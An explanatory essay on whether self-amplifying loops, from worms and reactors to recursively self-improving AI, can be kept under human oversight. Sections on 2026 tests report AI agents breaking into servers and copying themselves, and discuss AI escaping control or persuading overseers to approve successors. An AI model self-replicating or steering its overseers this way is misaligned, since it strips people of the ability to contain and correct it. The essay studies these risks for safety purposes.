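# Self-amplifying technology and whether self-improving AI can be governed

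## What makes a technological loop self-amplifying

A self-amplifying loop is a process whose output feeds back as input, so that each round makes the next one larger. Computer worms work this way, since each infected machine sends out more copies. So do nuclear chain reactions, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split other atoms. AI development has recently started to work this way too, as AI systems now write code and run experiments for their successors. Can people control such a process when it runs faster than they can follow and, with AI, when each new system may be more capable than the people and machines checking it?

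In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong the AI loop would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing power. The threshold is a 15 per cent rise in AI research productivity for each one-unit rise in model capability. They roughly estimate that the actual rise has been about 9 per cent since coding agents came into use, and they see ample evidence that this figure has been increasing.

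### Growth per round and growth per day

Two numbers from epidemiology describe how fast a loop grows. The reproduction number, R, is how much one unit of effect produces in the next round, such as how many people one sick person infects. The loop grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. The generation time, T, is the delay between one round and the next. R alone does not determine how fast the loop grows. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* (Parag, Thompson and Donnelly, 2022) gives the example of an R of 2, which means that infections roughly double with each generation, whether a generation lasts a day or a year.

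Putting the two together takes one step. Over n rounds a quantity grows by a factor of R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A stretch of time t holds t/T rounds, so growth over that time is R^(t/T). Written as continuous growth, e^(rt), this gives a growth rate per unit of time of

r = ln R / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. The doubling time is ln 2 / r. *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses, uses the same formula and states its assumption, which is that every generation interval equals the average one. Real intervals vary, and Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, took up the several competing equations that result. In one standard epidemic model the rate is (R − 1)/T instead. For an R of 1.1 the two formulas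 differ by only 5 per cent, though for an R of 2 the gap is more than 40.

If R is 1.1, each round is a tenth larger than the last, and the quantity doubles in about 7.3 rounds. That takes 3.6 years if a round lasts six months, and 51 days if it lasts a week. Suppose a committee meets every quarter to decide whether the loop may continue. The six-month loop grows by about 5 per cent between meetings, so the committee meets fourteen times before the quantity doubles. The weekly loop grows to about three and a half times its size between meetings. Although both loops grow by a tenth each round, the committee can supervise only the slow one.

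R does determine how much people must do to stop a loop. With an R of 2, an epidemic shrinks only if people prevent more than half of all transmissions, as Parag and colleagues note. The general share is 1 − 1/R, which is just over 9 per cent for an R of 1.1. So a loop that a small effort could stop may still grow out of control because nobody acts in time. R and T can also change, through selection among copies that vary (such copies are called replicators) or because the loop improves its own machinery, as AI research may.

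### The four steps of oversight

Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does, understand it, decide what to do about it and change it in time. Oversight of a loop can fail at any of these steps. People may not see the growth because nobody measures it, or because the figures arrive several rounds late. They may have the figures but not understand them. Committees put off decisions even when they understand the figures, and people with a veto often have reasons not to use it. People who do decide to stop the loop may find that they can't, or that they would lose too much by doing so.

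Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), based a general argument on how long these steps take. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that people can lose control of a machine because they act too slowly, just as a driver who brakes too late still hits the wall. Wiener was disputing the common belief that a machine produces only what people put into it and therefore always stays open to correction. He granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but the machine may finish its task long before they do, and criticism then comes too late to change anything.

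His evidence was modest. Checkers programs of the time adjusted their strategy by studying past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the person who had programmed them. His argument relies more on analogies. A patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because the nerves do not signal the body's position, illustrates a failure to sense what is happening. The owner of an automatic bottle factory set to maximum output goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The sorcerer's apprentice can see the flood as his enchanted broom keeps fetching water, but he does not know the spell to stop it and might drown before he could find one in his master's library.

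Wiener's argument about fast machines applies where people are the brake and the machine does not wait for them, so an engineer can answer it with an automatic brake that works at the machine's speed, or with a machine that halts until somebody gives permission. But requiring permission is a weaker safeguard if people approve steps they don't understand. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers an arrangement in which an AI system does all the work of building the next one and people only approve the steps. At some point they may no longer follow what is going on, and let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge who must rule on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on questions they know well, people will find it hard to refuse a system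 that reasons better than they do.

Describing all this as a race between capability and control would oversimplify it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a "capability–control gap" but warns against reading too much into it. There is no agreed measure of either capability or control. A widening gap may still leave a safe margin, and a constant gap may already be dangerous.

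### The Collingridge dilemma

Wiener's problem arises while a machine is running. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described a similar problem that arises over the years as a technology spreads. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the central passage. Early on, people can control a technology but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". It is costly largely because firms, investors and users have by then arranged their affairs around the technology and will defend it.

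Some regulation has succeeded, so the dilemma cannot be strictly true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, cites the safety record of civil aviation and the control of air pollution, where governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up. The article adds that catching up late counts as success only if the delay brings no sudden collapse or irreversible change. Delay is riskier with a self-amplifying loop than with a car fleet, because the quantity that regulators are learning about keeps multiplying while they learn. The article also lists the kinds of risk that have proved hardest to manage, including those from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits AI.

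Collingridge believed societies could keep some control over technology. He advised them to keep several technical options open, to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can correct (he called this corrigibility), and to stop any one technology from becoming too entrenched. Many small units leave more room to change course than a few very large ones. Following this advice preserves people's freedom to act later, even though they don't yet know what they will need to do, and that is probably the best they can do at the early stage.

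### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that AI might be a loop of this kind is older than most of the field. The statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could go to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the version that people still cite. Set out in steps, it runs:

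1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. If people built it, it could design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could do the same, and so could the next.
5. Therefore there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

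Steps 1 to 3 establish one improvement. An explosion also requires each improvement to make the next at least as easy, a premise Good left unstated. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. It could fail because of diminishing returns. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good said, but the total improvement over the endless series is only about 21 per cent.

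In the terms used above, this loop has an R of 0.5. Here R measures the size of each percentage gain relative to the one before, whereas for a worm it counts copies. A worm grows exponentially at a constant R above 1, but AI capability would already grow exponentially at an R of exactly 1, and faster than exponentially at an R above 1.

Chalmers mentions other ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Some critics deny that intelligence is a single measurable thing, but the thesis could still hold for a narrower ability, such as programming, provided that better programmers can build still better programmers and that other abilities people care about improve along with it. Whether they would is a separate question for each ability; Chalmers finds it more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

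The generation time could shrink as well. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process long before that. This "speed explosion" is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, because designers could become faster without becoming cleverer, or the reverse.

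Good does mention control, in a clause that Chalmers's quotation leaves out. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the full sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*: the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So Good expected the machine to tell people how to oversee it. He asked of the later machines, designed by other machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Chalmers leaves more room for people to intervene, because his conclusion holds only in the absence of "defeaters", one of which is active prevention.

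### Four meanings of recursive self-improvement

The AI loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, in which AI systems improve their successors, which in turn do the same. Full RSI means that this happens without human involvement, but many people use the term more loosely, and it has at least four meanings. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that was to list the conditions for going ahead with RSI, and its members soon realized that they had to be clearer about what they meant by it.

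| Term | Meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | AI systems do part of the work of building their successors, and people do the rest | How much faster the work goes |
| Full automation of AI research | AI systems do all of the work | Whether progress speeds up or slows down |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up even if human labour and computing power stop growing | How long this lasts |
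| Explosion | Capability goes to infinity in a finite time | Where physical limits would cut it off |

AI already assists researchers. Fully automating research would not guarantee acceleration, because new ideas might become harder to find faster than the AI researchers improve. Acceleration could also begin before full automation, since its definition requires the number of human researchers to be constant, not zero. A rule that took effect only at full automation could therefore miss an acceleration that began earlier.

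Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. Progress accelerates by itself if a one per cent rise in A raises the speed at which A improves by more than one per cent. That effect has two parts:

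(direct effect of A on the speed of improvement) + (effect of A on AI capability × effect of AI capability on the speed of improvement) > 1

The direct effect reflects whether past discoveries make further ones easier or harder, and in industries from farming to semiconductors it is well below 1. The other two effects form the AI loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. These two are multiplied together and added to the direct effect. If the direct effect is 0.3 and the other two are 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.7, and growth slows even though AI is doing useful research. A shortage of human judgement, data or computing power for experiments could lower these numbers as the loop proceeds, so an acceleration may begin and then fade.

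An explosion needs the total to stay above 1. If the total stayed at 2, and A started at 1 and at first grew at a rate of 100 per cent a year, A would reach 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months, and infinity at the end of the year. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, note that frictions in finite systems typically slow such growth long before that point, producing an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows where the frictions in automated AI research will set in. The eventual levelling-off only partly helps a supervisor. A loop that levels off at a thousand times its starting size has doubled about ten times. With an R of 1.1 and one round a week, that takes about seventeen months, during which a quarterly committee meets five times.

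## Computer worms and the argument that copying escapes its makers

A computer worm, a program that runs by itself and sends complete working copies of itself to other machines, is about the simplest self-amplifying loop anyone has built. Worms don't become more capable as they spread, so they show how much trouble copying can cause without self-improvement. The first worms had peaceful purposes. Between 1979 and 1981, researchers at Xerox PARC, a laboratory in California, wrote some that did useful work across a network, though a few "got away" during tests, according to *The Internet Worm Program* (1988), an analysis by Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University.

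### The Morris worm and its one-in-seven exception

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, began writing a worm in October 1988 and released it on 2 November. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit Court of Appeals upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate how poor the security of computer networks was. He wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention, so he meant it to use little computing time and keep only one copy on each machine. Multiple copies would slow a machine, eventually crash it, and reveal the worm.

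In *The Internet Worm Incident*, written before the trial, Spafford (1991) was less willing to guess at a motive. The code contained nothing that would damage files, but also nothing that would stop the spread. Spafford thought it unlikely that Morris had started the worm by accident or had meant it to stay small.

To keep to one copy per machine, each new copy of the worm checked whether another was already running there. If it found one, one of the two, chosen at random, would quit. Morris realized that system administrators could protect a machine by making it falsely answer that it already had a copy, so he programmed the worm to stay regardless one time in seven.

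The court's account of the exception differs slightly from the code. The court said the worm copied itself anyway at every seventh "yes", but programmers who took the worm apart, including Eichin and Rochlis in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989), found that each new copy had a one-in-seven chance of skipping the check altogether. Spafford called these copies "immortal".

Even a one-in-seven exception lets the worm keep multiplying after every vulnerable machine holds a copy. Without the exception, a new arrival would leave the total unchanged, because either it or the copy already there would quit. With the exception, every seven arrivals add one permanent copy on average. The number of arrivals is roughly proportional to the number of copies sending them, so the total keeps growing exponentially, at about a seventh of the earlier rate. Morris had removed the limit on the number of copies,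 and only the collapse of the machines would now stop the growth.

Morris also expected shutdowns to clear away surplus copies, since a copy died when its machine was shut down, typically every week or two. That would have worked if reinfection had been as slow as he estimated, but it was far faster. One machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell in a single night. Had they all succeeded, about 32 copies that would not quit on their own would have been running on it by morning.

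The check had other faults, some of which made each other worse. Eichin and Rochlis found that when several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds, only one would listen for later copies, and no later check could remove the others. On an overloaded machine the check could time out, so the new copy stayed and added to the load. Even a copy that lost the coin toss kept working for a while before it quit. The worm would probably have overrun some machines even without the exception, although Spafford thought the exception was likely the main cause of the overload.

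The worm quickly overloaded computers. It was running at MIT by about 6 p.m. and at Stanford by 9. It reached the University of Utah at 11:49 p.m., and within an hour a measure of load there, normally below 10, had climbed to 100. Princeton's main machine crashed soon after midnight.

Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. Eichin and Rochlis, who were at MIT, trace the usual figure of 6,000 to a television interview. On the Thursday evening, their colleagues told the crew that the Internet had about 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10 per cent of MIT's 2,000 were infected. The 10 per cent was "a pure guess", but reporters applied it to the whole Internet, and many then gave 6,000 as a minimum. Spafford put the share at less than 5 per cent, or under 3,000 machines, whereas Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, put it at 5 per cent or more. A report from Stanford that the worm had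 reached most of the campus's Unix machines, some 2,500 in all, is hard to reconcile with Spafford's estimate.

### The remedy that arrived too late

Morris soon noticed that the worm was spreading much faster than he had expected and phoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 on Thursday morning Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list for network specialists. It listed three steps for stopping the worm, one of which closed a hole that the people fighting it had not yet identified.

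The message then sat in a queue because machines and network links were overloaded and a computer that relayed mail between networks was out of service for most of the crisis. Spafford puts the delay at well over 24 hours. The routing record that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce shows the message reaching MIT at 5:59 on Saturday morning, fifty hours after Sudduth sent it, but their text gives a delay of about 26 hours.

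Defenders caused part of the blockage. Many sites switched off their mail or disconnected from the network as soon as they learned of the worm. Eichin and Rochlis call switching off mail a serious mistake, because the worm had other ways in and the sites could no longer receive instructions for removing it. A warning that Spafford sent at 8:18 on Thursday morning reached the University of Maryland at 9 that evening. New patches from Berkeley arrived corrupted.

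So Morris completed three of the four steps of oversight within hours. He saw the growth, understood it and decided to stop it. But he could not act on that decision, because he had built no way to halt the worm and its traffic had helped block his only remaining channel.

Other people did stop the worm. Programmers at Berkeley had interim countermeasures by 5 a.m. on Thursday, less than twelve hours after the release, and most machines were back on the network by the following Tuesday. Participants at a review meeting gave nearly all the credit to informal contacts among Unix experts, who knew whom to phone. The reinfection also helped, because it overloaded machines and made people notice the worm. If Morris's rule had worked as he intended, the worm might have gone undetected for much longer.

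A court sentenced Morris to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Estimates of the cost of dealing with the worm ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. On appeal, he argued that the government had to prove he meant to cause a loss. The Second Circuit held that intent to gain unauthorized access was enough. Under that ruling, a person who releases such a program is responsible for the damage even if he did not expect it to grow as it did.

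### Slammer and the limits of human reaction

People had hours to respond to the Morris worm but only minutes to respond to Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds and that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The doubling time applies to the first minute, according to SDSC, a supercomputer centre in San Diego. At that pace, one infected machine would become 75,000, the minimum estimate of Slammer's total, in about sixteen doublings, or a little over two minutes. In practice, the spread slowed after about three minutes because the worm's own traffic had filled the network.

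*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) compares Slammer with an earlier worm, Code Red, which infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001. The number of machines infected by Code Red doubled every 37 minutes. At a steady rate, it would take about eleven hours to grow from one machine to that total, roughly the time that Berkeley's programmers needed for their first countermeasures in 1988. Both worms looked for victims by trying addresses at random. Slammer spread faster mostly because its generation time was shorter. Code Red had to wait for replies from the machines it contacted, while Slammer fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and did not need to wait for a reply.

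Administrators reacted well by human standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was unusually easy to recognize and to block without harming anything else. This relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Slammer carried no destructive code, but it still led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Moore and colleagues point out that a worm could instead stop transmitting after ten minutes. People might then need hours or days to identify the attack, and might never find many of the infected machines.

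They concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic, which is an engineer's answer to Wiener's problem. People can still help, but they must act before a worm starts to spread. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited before the flaw became public, and the worm infected only machines whose owners had not installed it.

### Machines as things that evolve

Neither worm evolved. Each copy of the Morris worm used a fresh random number to determine whether it became immortal, so the copies sent out by an immortal one were no more likely to be immortal than any others. If copies had inherited the trait, lines that never checked for other copies on the same machine would have outlasted lines that did, and the worm would have become harder to remove without anybody designing it to. When selection acts on copying, the thing copied changes towards whatever gets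 it copied more.

The novelist Samuel Butler applied the idea to technology in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*. He argued that machines were evolving much as animals had, only faster, and that people were doing the breeding for them. He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and proposed destroying every machine while people still could. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by pointing out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee either, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.

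Butler's letter lacked a general account of what it takes to evolve. The biologist Richard Dawkins provided one in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) with the concept of a replicator, which is information that passes accurately from one physical carrier to the next. Genes are replicators. The plants and animals that carry them are "vehicles", which, strictly speaking, leave no copies of themselves when they die. A gene becomes common because it is good at getting copied, and this may harm the vehicle. Dawkins suggested that culture also has replicators, which he named memes. These are the songs, habits, techniques and beliefs that people pick up by imitating each other.

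### Blackmore's third replicator

The British psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *Temes*, an essay from 2010, takes the argument one stage further. Her premises are roughly these:

1. Wherever information is copied with variation, and only some of the variants last long enough to leave copies, new designs appear without a designer.
2. Genes were the first replicator on Earth. When our ancestors became good at imitation, they released a second one, memes.
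3. The products of one replicator can become the copying machinery of the next. Genes built human bodies, and human brains then began copying memes.
4. Human culture has built computers, and computers are beginning to copy, vary and select information on their own.

Blackmore concludes that a third replicator is emerging. She called it the teme, short for "technological meme", and changed the name to "treme" in 2014 because people kept misspelling the first one. It would spread whether or not it benefited people, since selection depends only on success at being copied. She expects temes to consume ever more energy and resources, and describes people as "stepping stones from one replicator to the next". Her conclusion depends mostly on premise 4, so it matters what she would accept as evidence that machines are doing the work.

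Blackmore's standard for what counts as a teme became stricter over time. In *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*, she treated the information that books, phones and computers copy as the beginning of the third replicator, and wrote in notes on a 2008 talk that there were already plenty of temes. In 2010, after readers had pressed her for a definition, she offered "information copied, varied and selected by machine". Books and cars fail this test because they are passive. Most of the Internet also fails, because people wrote the texts and other people chose which ones to pass on. She guessed that the amount of true temetic information was tiny but growing.

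Of the three processes, copying is trivial for computers and nearly perfect. For variation, Blackmore points to programs that recombine old texts into new essays or poems. Her main example of selection is the search engine, which picks a few pages out of billions. This example is weaker than it looks because in most searches a person still wants and chooses the information. Blackmore said as much to a reader who described how search engines had helped him to connect ideas, replying that he was still the one "wanting and choosing the information". Her better examples are cases where no person looks at the result, such as spam websites that programs generate, filters that delete spam, and worms whose authors have abandoned them.

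The roboticist Alan Winfield gave a clearer example in the discussion of Blackmore's essay. His laboratory in Bristol had small robots that imitated each other's movements. They copied imperfectly and chose which observed movements to perform, and movements many imitations later still had inherited features. Blackmore thought the robots might be among the first autonomous teme machines. Their batteries lasted about an hour and a half. Machines can therefore carry out variation, selection and inheritance and remain entirely under control, as long as people supply the power.

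### Do replicators matter, and who selects?

John Wilkins, a philosopher of biology and former meme enthusiast, objected to the whole framework in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (Evolving Thoughts, 2009). He argued that Dawkins had made a general theory out of one special case, the gene. Wilkins accepts that culture evolves, but he thinks hardly anything in it has the discrete, digital structure of a gene. Dawkins's own example was wearing a baseball cap backwards, and Wilkins asks how many degrees the cap must be turned to count as backwards.

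Even DNA does not replicate by itself. It needs a cell, an environment and a process of development. Wilkins once helped isolate some for a school project, and it slowly decayed in its test tube. He argues that evolution requires reproducers, a term he takes from the philosopher James Griesemer for material things that cause other things like themselves to exist. Digital copying is one way to get reproducers, but it always depends on other things to work.

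Blackmore replied to the older version of this complaint that only some memes are discrete and only some form lineages. She also accepted that most memes have no clear division between replicator and vehicle, because people usually copy the finished product (a tune, say) rather than instructions for making it. She thinks new replicators start out that way and later move towards copying instructions, as factories and some software already do.

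That seems a fair defence of memes, but it doesn't answer Wilkins's point about machinery. His point about digital structure is weaker against temes than against memes, because computer files *are* digital and copy exactly. Wilkins's view doesn't make technology any safer, since he says that if people make reproducers, those will evolve too. It mainly changes where one would look for control. A file on a disk is as inert as DNA in a tube, so whoever controls the computers, the electricity and the network connections has some control over the copying, whatever the file contains.

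A more common objection is that people still do the selecting. In *Memes and the Singularity* (2009), published by The NESS, a sceptics' society in New England, the neurologist Steven Novella argued that the cycle is incomplete without people, because they supply the context in which the information has a use. He liked Blackmore's idea but doubted that anyone could say when the line had been crossed, especially if people and machines keep working closely together. Blackmore conceded in 2010 that people still did most of the varying and selecting, but wrote that this was changing.

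Another reader, Hans-Cees Speel, asked why temes need a separate category when laws, religions and bureaucracies also escape the people who made them. Blackmore answered that institutions still run on human brains, and that a new replicator requires new machinery for all three processes. This criterion is clear, but it makes whether temes exist a separate question from whether people are in control. Institutions can get out of hand even when people do all the selecting, and a machine can select by a rule that people wrote and can rewrite, as a spam filter does.

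Plant breeders have steered the evolution of crops for thousands of years by deciding which plants leave seed. They never controlled evolution as a whole, and didn't need to. So I think a breeder would naturally say that Blackmore goes too far when she claims that "you cannot gain control over a vast dynamic process from the inside". Her later pieces, listed in *Tremes*, include a 2015 blog post titled "AI is already evolving beyond our control". Blackmore herself said that the real test of her idea would be whether it led to useful predictions that people could check, and AI systems are now the obvious place to check them.

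### AI systems in 2026

Her first condition, copying, has changed the most. The usual test is whether an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer) can set up a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication. In spring 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published a set of tests called RepliBench. The models of the time managed many of the component tasks but posed no credible threat of replicating on their own. That September, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) still found significant obstacles to lasting replication. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), from the same month, was less reassuring. It found that the risk of self-replication was widespread across 21 agents and depended heavily on the situation.

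By May 2026, agents had shown in tests that they could spread between vulnerable servers as a worm does. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a report from the research group Palisade, found that three models that anyone can download could each break into a new machine and copy themselves to it. The copies could then do the same to further machines, and one chain ran to three such steps.

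They would spread more slowly than Slammer. The smallest of the three has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model). If each is one byte, sending a copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half minutes, during which Slammer could have doubled some 25 times. Each new host also needs enough memory and processing power to run the model, and most computers don't have it. But the transfer would still take much less time than Code Red took to double, so a shortage of suitable machines would protect people more than the file's size would.

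These copies were exact, so there were no differences for selection to act on. AI systems meet Blackmore's second condition, variation, in other ways. They write new text and code, and some of it goes into training later models, which can pick up traits from it.

They only partly meet the condition of selection. Programs already score a model's answers during training and filter the text used to train the next model, often without anyone reading the answers or the text. By Blackmore's definition, some of that text must count as temes. But people choose the scoring rules, and companies decide which models to build on, release or withdraw. As with the search engine, machines do much of the sorting, but people can still redirect the process.

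All three conditions have come together in small experiments. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, found that small language models can replicate and evolve, improving under selection and adapting to narrow niches. Leading large models can write such replicators, but it is currently technically and economically infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching its offspring. Hintze also found a possible limit on the process. Selection tends to make mutations rarer, and a language model can switch off its own mutations completely, which no organism can do. It would then keep copying itself without evolving further.

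Blackmore wrote in 2008 that people would become redundant if teme machines could replicate themselves. The models in the 2026 tests fall well short of that, because they copied software onto computers that people had built and were powering. People therefore still have the kind of control that Wilkins's argument suggests, but using it could take a lot of work. According to the Palisade report, people cannot contain a self-spreading agent at a single point and have to disable every copy. In 1988, the remedy for the Morris worm was published and most of the network was back to normal within a week, but monitors were still recording infection attempts from leftover copies in early December.

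## How the first nuclear reactor kept a chain reaction under control

In 1942, under the stands of a stadium at the University of Chicago, physicists led by Enrico Fermi started a chain reaction that they could speed up, hold steady or stop. Morris, by contrast, had no way to stop his worm once he had released it.

When a neutron hits the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus usually splits, or fissions, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape from the material, and others end up in atoms that don't split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. When k is exactly 1, the reaction is critical, meaning it just sustains itself.

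### Chicago Pile-1

The reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a heap of about 385 tons of graphite bricks with 46 tons of uranium and uranium oxide spread through it. Graphite slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium-235. A larger heap also loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the surface, so k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, rose with each layer. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) explains how the group worked out beforehand which layer would bring k to 1.

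The reactor's builders used the few neutrons that uranium emits spontaneously. While k is below 1, each of these neutrons starts a chain that dies out after producing 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. As k approaches 1, the total grows without limit and its inverse falls to zero.

Every night the group left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. To allow for the pile's growing size, they divided the square of its effective radius by the reading. The result fell from 390 at layer 15 to 25 at layer 51 and 9.5 at layer 54. A straight line through the last two points reaches zero just before layer 56. Well before that layer, they had inserted strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and they removed the strips once a day to check how close the pile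 was to a self-sustaining chain reaction. They stopped building at layer 57. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006.

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) retells the events of 2 December 1942 from a history by Richard Rhodes. The group pulled out the last rod in steps, and at each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. Before the first step, Fermi pointed out where on the chart the pen would stop. At 11:30 a.m. a safety rod crashed into the pile, although k was still below 1, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the trace would keep climbing without levelling off, which it did.

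The group had several ways to stop the chain reaction. Any one of the cadmium strips could bring k below 1. Magnetic catches held back two safety rods that weights would otherwise pull into the pile. Three detectors, each with its own circuit, could release the catches if the neutron count passed a set limit, and the rods would then go in within about two seconds. There were also safeguards worked by hand. According to Argonne National Laboratory, the physicist Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding another safety rod.

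Fermi reported that the automatic device ended the first run, at a power that the Nuclear Museum gives as half a watt. The American Physical Society says that Fermi shut the pile down himself after 28 minutes. Fermi's report is probably the better source because it is closer to the event and includes the chart from that day.

The experiment was still risky because the pile had no radiation shielding and no cooling. The official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission, quoted by OSTI, a US government science archive, called it a "gamble" in one of the most crowded parts of the country. Fermi had persuaded his superior, Arthur Compton, that the calculations ruled out a runaway reaction.

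### The neutrons that arrive late

The pile was easy to control. An operator pulled the last strip out, waited a few minutes for the power to reach the desired level, and pushed the strip back to the point where k was 1. After that, the operator only had to move it a centimetre or two now and then, mostly to correct for changes in air pressure. The group had built a motor-driven rod to do this automatically but hardly used it.

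Fermi credited a small share of neutrons that come out late. Of the neutrons from uranium-235, about 99.35 per cent are prompt, meaning that they leave at the moment of fission. The other 0.65 per cent come from the fragments of split atoms, which decay over the following seconds or minutes. An example in the Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, a training handbook, has a generation time of 0.00005 seconds for prompt neutrons and 12.5 seconds for delayed ones. The average is

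0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.081 seconds

and nearly all of it comes from the one neutron in about 150 that is late. With this average and a k of 1.0006, the growth formula given earlier yields a doubling time of about a minute and a half. That fits the pile, for which Fermi reported a doubling roughly every minute and later accounts usually give two minutes. If all neutrons were prompt, the power would double every 0.06 seconds, or about a thousand times a minute. Some reactors have slower prompt neutrons. nuceng.ca's *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a text on Canadian reactors, uses a generation time of 0.001 seconds, which would still mean 52 doublings a minute.

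The delay limits how fast the reaction grows only while the reaction depends on the late neutrons. At a k of 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone have a multiplication factor of 1.0006 × 0.9935, or about 0.9941. This is below 1, so each burst of prompt neutrons dies away, and the reaction grows only because late neutrons keep starting new bursts. Once k passes 1/0.9935, or about 1.0065, the prompt neutrons sustain the reaction without the late ones. Physicists call this point prompt criticality.

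A single average no longer works near that point, so the doubling times below come from solving separate equations for prompt and delayed neutrons with the handbook's figures.

| k | Multiplication factor of prompt neutrons alone | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0006 | 0.9941 | about 1.5 minutes |
| 1.003 | 0.9965 | 10 seconds |
| 1.006 | 0.9995 | 0.8 seconds |
| 1.008 | 1.0014 | 0.024 seconds |
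| 1.010 | 1.0034 | 0.010 seconds |

When k rises from 1.006 to 1.008, the doubling time falls by a factor of about 35. In one second, power would a little more than double at a k of 1.006, but at 1.008 it would grow by a factor of about five trillion if the reactor could survive that long.

This delay is a property of the fuel, so engineers can't lengthen it. Plutonium-239 gives off only about 0.2 per cent of its neutrons late, according to the Department of Energy's *Delayed Neutron Fractions for Various Fuels* (1993), so a reactor running on it has less than a third of the margin of one running on uranium-235.

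### The SL-1 accident

On 3 January 1961 a reactor in Idaho became prompt critical. SL-1 was a small US Army prototype for powering radar stations in the Arctic, and it had been off for eleven days. Three men were reconnecting its control rods to the motors that moved them, which required lifting the central rod about three inches by hand. *The SL-1 Reactor* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024) recounts that scratch marks later showed the rod had come out 26¼ inches. *What Caused the SL-1 Accident?*, on the specialist blog Atomic Insights, puts criticality at 16.7 inches and prompt criticality at 20. People could have managed the chain reaction between those two points, which were a little over three inches apart.

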